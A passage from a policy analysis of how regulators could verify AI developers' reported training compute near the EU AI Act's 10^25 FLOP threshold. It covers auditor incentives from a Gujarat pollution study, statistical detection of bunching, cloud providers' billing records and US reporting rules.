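- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to some factories to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their results matched the engineers' results.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (smoke and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, the same bunching as in Spain, though here the auditors produced it for their clients.

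Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly only under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The factories then reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out how much they were polluting.

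The changes were introduced together, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from central payment alone. An auditor who receives a fixed fee but whose measurements are never rechecked might become careless instead of corrupt.

Casper and colleagues propose that an auditor check a developer's itemised account of its compute. If the developer chose and paid that auditor, the Gujarat results suggest that many totals might be reported just below the 10^25 threshold. The problem would probably be milder than in Gujarat, because AI developers are more visible than the factories there and a large audit firm has a reputation to protect. The AI Act avoids this problem in official evaluations because the Commission appoints the outside experts.

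Repeat measurements would be difficult, however, because a training run happens only once. An engineer can measure a factory's smoke again the next week, but someone who checks the first auditor's work on a training run a year later has to rely on the same logs, unless the developer retrains the model at a cost of millions of dollars.

### Could researchers find bunching among AI models?

In principle, someone could repeat the Spanish analysis with Epoch AI's public estimates of training compute and look for more models than expected just below 10^25 FLOP. Such an analysis would face three obstacles, and more data would remove only the first.

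Very few models would be near the threshold. Kumar and Manning's forecast implied that about 10 models would be between 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Their assumption of roughly equal numbers at each scale suggests about 10 more in an equally wide range below the threshold, from 7.7 × 10^24 to 10^25. The table shows what would happen if the developers of some models above the threshold moved their figures below it. It also shows how often chance alone would put at least the resulting number of models below the threshold if each of the 20 was equally likely to be on either side.

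| Models that move | Just below the threshold | Just above | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 59% |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 25% |
| 3 | 13 | 7 | 13% |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 2% |

Researchers usually want this probability below 5% before they take a result seriously. Even if everyone knew every model's compute exactly, half of the developers just above the threshold would have to move below it for the pattern to meet that standard.

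Nobody outside the developers knows a model's training compute exactly. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of a factor of 3 for its most confident estimates. If its errors have that range and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, only about 16% of the models that belong in the band just below the threshold would have an estimate in that band. If five extra models moved into the band, on average fewer than one of them would have an estimate there.

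Using a wider range doesn't help much. With a factor of 3 on each side, there might be 40 models below the threshold and 40 above. If five moved from above to below, the split would be 45 to 35, and chance alone would put at least 45 below the threshold about 16% of the time. A developer that lowered its figure from 1.05 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^24 would barely shift the estimates.

Rounding would produce a misleading cluster of estimates at exactly 10^25, because the threshold is a round number and people who aren't sure of a figure tend to choose a round one. Inflection described its model's compute as "about 10^25", and an analyst with little information might well write the same. The cluster would then reflect rounding more than the law. Researchers could look for a similar cluster in the years before December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the threshold, but very few models were that large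 at the time.

The last obstacle is that Epoch AI tries to estimate the compute that developers actually used. If a developer trained with 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP and falsely recorded 9.6 × 10^24, a good outside estimate would still be near 1.15 × 10^25, and no bunching would appear unless Epoch AI had copied the developer's figure. Bunching would also appear if developers had trained with less compute. Even a perfect version of Epoch AI's database could therefore be used to detect lawful avoidance of the threshold, but not false reporting.

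Testing for false figures requires the figures that developers record, on both sides of the threshold. The equivalent figures are public under the DSA, but the AI Office would have to collect developers' compute figures, for example by requesting the technical documentation of every model it knows of above 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It could then compare them with outside estimates. Bunching in the developers' figures but not in the outside estimates would suggest false or favourable counting, although the small number of models would limit how sure anyone could be.

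The documentation might also allow a version of the Spanish cost comparison, with chip-hours in place of materials. If the developer of the invented model reported its chips and days truthfully but claimed to have stopped at 26 trillion tokens, the implied utilisation would fall from 39% to 34%. That figure would not stand out for one model, since openly documented models range from 24% to 35%. But if developers just below the threshold consistently had lower implied utilisation than those well below it, the AI Office would have a good reason to ask for their logs.

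## What cloud providers' records would change

When a developer rents its chips, the compute provider also has a record of their use, because it needs to know how many chips each customer used, and for how long, to bill them. A regulator could cross-check the developer's own figure against that record. The main weakness is that the provider's record shows how much capacity it supplied, but not how much of it went into training a particular model.

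### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what providers know about their customers. It draws on interviews with six commercial providers and the privacy policies of several more, and it sorts the records into five groups.

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
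| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly |
| Data on the whole cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but training would become less efficient |
| Data on each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, but training would become less efficient |
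| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Doesn't apply |

A provider can apply the hardware-based method to its billing data alone by assuming a utilisation rate. If it also measures how busy the chips were, it can use that figure instead.

In the invented example from earlier, the developer pre-trained its model for 27 days on 10,000 H100s, so the bill would show 6.48 million chip-hours. At full speed, those chips could have performed 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. At 20% to 60% utilisation, the total would be between 4.6 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU threshold. A provider that measured utilisation at 39% would get 9.0 × 10^24, the true figure for pre-training.

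A cloud provider's measurement of training compute could be higher than the total an honest developer reports, because the provider's instruments would count repeated calculations that the European Commission excludes from the legally required figure.

Heim and colleagues describe how a comparison might work. The developer tells the provider what it will use the chips for, and the provider checks whether the usage fits. If it doesn't, the provider refers the case to the regulator. The developer could use the same procedure to show that it had trained several small models instead of one large one. In a stricter version, the provider would ask for proof that the developer had notified the government, and only then supply enough capacity to pass the threshold.

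The main difficulty is telling one large model from several small ones. A bill for 3 × 10^25 FLOP could cover training one model with that much compute, training three with 10^25 each, or training one with 8 × 10^24 and then answering users' questions for many months. These activities leave different patterns of power use and network traffic, and in one set of tests software recognised AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

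### The penalty example with a second record

In the earlier penalty calculation, the smaller invented company would save €3 million by understating its compute and risk a €15 million fine, while the larger would save €30 million and risk a €600 million fine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a fine is 5% today, and that provider records would raise it to 50% for rented compute but not for compute the developer owns.

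| Invented company | Chance of a fine with provider records | Average result of understating today | Average result with provider records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, rents its chips | 50% | Gains €2.25 million | Loses €4.5 million |
| Smaller, owns its chips | 5% | Gains €2.25 million | Gains €2.25 million |
| Larger, rents its chips | 50% | Breaks even | Loses €270 million |
| Larger, owns its chips | 5% | Breaks even | Breaks even |

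Only the smaller company that rents its chips clearly changes its choice. The larger company was already at its break-even point, and any damage to its reputation would have been enough to keep it honest. The smaller company that owns its chips keeps understating.

A company wouldn't buy its own chips just to avoid the cross-check, because they would cost far more than the €2.25 million at stake here.

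The result also depends on the size of the fine. With a fine of a third of the maximum, the smaller company's break-even point was a 60% chance of being fined, so a 50% chance wouldn't deter it.

The 50% is also a high estimate. A cross-check would raise the chance of a fine that far only if an independent record existed, it differed from the developer's figure by more than honest error could explain, and the regulator had both figures and could rule out innocent uses of the remaining compute.

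### Developers that own their data centres

Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to them, so that a company can't avoid the rules by calling its usage internal. But a developer that is also the provider keeps both records, so comparing them shows only whether they agree.

They also suggest a chip registry, in which companies would report sales and transfers of advanced chips. A registry would show how many chips a developer has but not how it uses them. At 39% utilisation, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, enough to train eleven models like the invented one. A regulator who knew only that a company owned that many chips could therefore infer little about whether any one model crossed 10^25 FLOP.

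This gap matters less for the EU threshold than it might seem. The developers with the most to gain from slightly understating their compute are small and new to the rules, and they are more likely to rent a cluster because buying one costs so much.

Renting compute from two companies is a more practical way to weaken the record. Heim and colleagues compare this to money launderers breaking up a payment to stay below a bank's reporting limit. They think a well-placed threshold would make splitting difficult. If the threshold is just above the compute used for the largest existing models and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to spread its training over more than ten providers.

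That argument worked for the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2024, but not for the EU's threshold of 10^25, which the largest models now exceed about fiftyfold. The developer of the invented model could pre-train it with one provider, using 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and do the post-training and synthetic data generation with another. Neither provider would see a customer above 10^25, and the developer might have ordinary commercial reasons for splitting the work. Someone would have to add the two records together to find that the model had crossed the threshold, and Ansari notes that each provider's data currently stays with that provider.

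### Providers with a stake in the developer

Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and also rent it chips. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such partnerships, because both companies profit when the developer makes rapid progress. The US Federal Trade Commission opened a competition inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024.

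The incentive looks weaker when the false report is about training compute. Suppose a provider owns a fifth of a developer that would save €30 million by understating its compute. The provider's share of the saving would be €6 million, which is very little to a company the size of Microsoft compared with the risk of a scandal involving its whole cloud business. OpenAI and Anthropic are also well past the point where a slightly lower figure would help them in the EU. A provider might be more tempted to help its partner release a model sooner, since months of extra sales could be worth far more than the compliance costs.

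Smaller providers could be a bigger problem, even if they own no shares in the developer. If one start-up accounts for half of a provider's revenue, the provider has a strong reason to keep that start-up happy. Developers choose and pay their compute providers, just as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors.

But an auditor lost nothing by reporting a false reading, whereas a provider that records too few chip-hours would normally lose money. Because the customer wants a small bill and the provider wants a large one, billing data is probably accurate unless they have made a separate arrangement. A provider willing to help a customer understate its compute would more likely bill the true hours and give the regulator a lower number. Anyone who saw the invoices could then expose the discrepancy. Invoices offer less protection when an investor supplies computing capacity instead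 of cash, because nobody may need to pay them.

The Gujarat experiment also suggests a remedy. A regulator can't assign cloud companies to developers at random, but it can check some of the providers' reports against invoices, electricity bills and chip purchases, and punish providers whose reports don't match. These checks are easier than repeating a training run, because the invoices still exist a year later. Heim and colleagues would also protect whistleblowers and perhaps license providers, so that a dishonest one could lose its licence.

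### Gaps too small to prove anything

Suppose an independent provider supplied all the chips to the three developers from the discussion of detection, that each used H100s at 39% utilisation, and that the provider has only its billing data. Each developer recorded 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true totals were 1.2, 3 and 50 times that figure. Dividing the recorded figure by the billed capacity gives the utilisation that each developer would have to defend.

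| True total | H100-hours on the bill | Utilisation implied by the recorded figure | Is the true total within 30% of the recorded figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.3 million | 33% | Yes |
| 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 21 million | 13% | No |
| 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 346 million | 0.8% | No |

A utilisation of 33% is ordinary, so the first developer's bill would not raise suspicion. Even a perfect measurement would show a gap of only 20%, and the Commission accepts an error of that size in an honest estimate. The regulator would therefore still need drafts or emails to show that the developer knew its figure was too low.

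The second developer would have to explain why its chips ran at 13% utilization, well below the usual range for language models. Provider records would add the most here, because outside estimates might miss the gap, while an ordinary bill would at least give the AI Office a reason to demand the logs. The third developer's figure is absurd, but outsiders would probably have noticed that without the records.

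### Getting both records to the regulator

Developers below 10^25 FLOP don't notify the Commission, so there may be no figure to compare with the provider's. A provider's report could still help the AI Office identify companies that had enough compute to cross the threshold but had never notified the Commission. The office currently has no routine way to find them.

The list of reported customers might be long. At 40% utilisation, 800 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in a year, and a company could easily rent that many to run finished models for its own customers. The AI Office would have to ask each company what it had used the chips for, or rely on providers to recognise training. Providers could shorten the list by reporting only customers that had thousands of connected chips at once. Heim and colleagues recommend tracking the rate at which a customer can use compute as well as the total,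 partly to catch developers that switch providers partway through training.

The two records might also end up in different countries. For example, an American provider could be renting chips in Norway to a French start-up, and the US government might object to the provider sending customer data to EU authorities. Heim and colleagues suggest that allies agree to have providers report to the government of the customer's country, perhaps on condition that the two governments share some of the information.

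### Moving the misstatement elsewhere

A developer confronted with a provider's record could do what the Ecuadorian firms did and accept the total but relabel most of the difference as something that doesn't count.

The developer whose true total was 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP had recorded 1.9 × 10^24 less than that. If it offset 96% of the difference, as those firms did, its recorded total would rise only from 9.6 to 9.7 × 10^24, still below the threshold. Nobody knows whether developers would do this, but they could attribute the compute to several uses that the Commission's rules exclude, including failed experiments, reward models and generating synthetic data that they have since published.

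Provider records can test some of these explanations. Pre-training keeps thousands of chips working together in a steady pattern for weeks, while experiments tend to be smaller and shorter. If a developer claimed that only the first 23 days of a 27-day run were training and the rest was a failed experiment, the provider's data might show the same chips working in the same pattern for all 27 days. The developer could reply that it had continued training but discarded the later version. To check that, the AI Office would have to examine the saved copies of the model, which only the developer has.

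Other items leave no useful trace in a cloud provider's records. For example, a provider can't tell whether synthetic data became public or which of a customer's models were trained on it. If the developer bought the data from another AI company, the compute used to generate it would appear on that company's account.

The assumed 50% chance of a fine is therefore much too high for small understatements near the threshold. If provider records raised the chance only from 5% to 10%, the smaller company would still gain €1.5 million on average by understating its compute. A 50% chance seems reasonable if a company understates its compute by a factor of 3 and uses an independent provider.

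### Exaggerated public claims

Provider records are better suited to exposing overstatement than understatement. They show the most compute a customer could have used, so a claim above that amount must be false, however the developer divided the compute between models.

Suppose a start-up tells investors that it trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but it rented only 2 million H100-hours. Even at full speed with 8-bit numbers, those chips could have performed only 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. Neither utilisation nor failed experiments could explain the difference, so the claim could be true only if the start-up had also used other chips.

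People who hear a developer's claim about its training compute can't check it against the cloud provider's records. Providers treat a customer's usage as confidential, and they have little reason to contradict a customer that is advertising how much it achieved with their chips. A duty to report to the AI Office wouldn't change this, because the office would have to protect the developer's business secrets. The Securities and Exchange Commission could demand the records in a fraud case, but it would need a reason to open one.

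Investors can check a developer's compute claim themselves by asking it to let its cloud provider confirm the number of chip-hours before they invest. A refusal would be a reason to doubt the claim. In future, chips might also produce a signed statement of the compute used without revealing the code or the data. Some chips, including the H100, already have a protected area designed for this kind of proof, but Heim and colleagues report that little work has been done on using it to verify training compute.

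Musk's claim of a hundredfold increase in training compute from Grok 2 to Grok 4 looks like the most exaggerated in this field. It would be hard to check in either way, because xAI trained Grok 4 in its own data centre.

### What the law asks of providers

No EU, US federal or US state rule in force in December 2026 appears to make compute providers report how much compute their customers use for training. The AI Act places its compute duties on developers, and Article 91 does not let the Commission demand information from the company that rented out the chips, so the AI Office would have to ask the suspected developer for its cloud invoices. EU data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have to report statistics such as power use and data traffic, but for the whole site, not for the training of individual models. The laws in California, New York and Illinois also place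 their duties on developers.

The United States came closer under Biden's executive order, *EO 14110*, which addressed in two ways the companies that own or rent out chips.

Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. The cluster that trained the invented model was a tenth of that size. The reports would have covered a cluster's capacity but not who used it.

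The order also told the Department of Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers that used their services to train large models that could help in cyberattacks. Until the department set its own criteria, this meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size just described. Each report had to identify the customer and disclose the existence of the training run. The order didn't require a compute figure, although the department could add one, and it didn't cover American customers.

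Under the department's January 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), a provider would have to report when it knew of a transaction that "could allow" a foreign customer to train such a model. American providers would also have to collect reports from foreign companies that resold their services.

President Trump then revoked the order, and the department appears never to have finalized this part of the rule. A separate part, which would require providers to verify the identity of all foreign customers, rests on a 2021 order and so kept its legal basis. The duty to report training runs never got beyond a proposal, so Ansari goes too far in arguing that Biden's order showed reporting by cloud providers to be workable.

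Trump's June 2026 order sets up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the tasks the order gives federal agencies, and none involves reports from compute providers. American export controls do apply to some training in the cloud. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* describes restrictions on helping to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries, even through a third party's cloud. Companies must watch for warning signs, but that is a different duty from reporting compute.

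### Arguments over a reporting duty

The best argument for a reporting duty is that providers already collect the evidence in their billing data. There are also far fewer large providers than customers, and governments already require banks and airlines to check their customers' identities and keep records. The duty would help most with the developers that are hardest to find, which rent their chips and never notify anyone. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, lists better tracking and detection of compute use among its three urgent recommendations.

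Heim and colleagues expect the burden to be small because few customers train at this scale. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 38,000 H100s at 34% utilisation (their own rough figure is 60,000). Their argument is good for the American threshold but weaker for the EU's, which takes a tenth as many chips to reach in the same time.

The American proposal met strong opposition, mostly to its wider requirement that providers identify every foreign customer. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to cover almost any online service that lets people enter information. The think tank ITIF argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had published too little evidence of the threat to justify the costs. Companies responding to an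 earlier consultation in 2021 expected substantial compliance costs and doubted that identity checks would stop skilled attackers. A duty limited to customers with thousands of connected chips would avoid many of these problems, because each provider would have few customers to report.

Confidentiality is a more serious objection. Competitors who see a record of chip-hours can work out when a developer started its next model and how large it will be, even if the record contains no code. Customers outside the United States may also worry about how the American government would use the data. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 it used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. If one country imposed the duty alone, some customers might move to providers elsewhere, and the regulator would get no records on them.

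The benefit to the EU may also be small. Kumar and Manning's forecast implied only a handful of new models near the threshold each year. Provider records are least useful for the models closest to it, and some developers will report honestly anyway.

Requiring providers to keep records without routinely reporting them might provide much of the benefit. Heim and colleagues would often let providers hold the data until a regulator has legal grounds to ask for it. In the EU, providers would have to keep chip-hours and any utilisation data for at least five years, the time the Commission normally has to impose a fine. The EU would also need a power to ask providers for the data directly. The AI Office could then check a developer it already suspected against records the developer didn't control. To find developers that nobody suspects, it would still need providers to report their largest customers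 without being asked.
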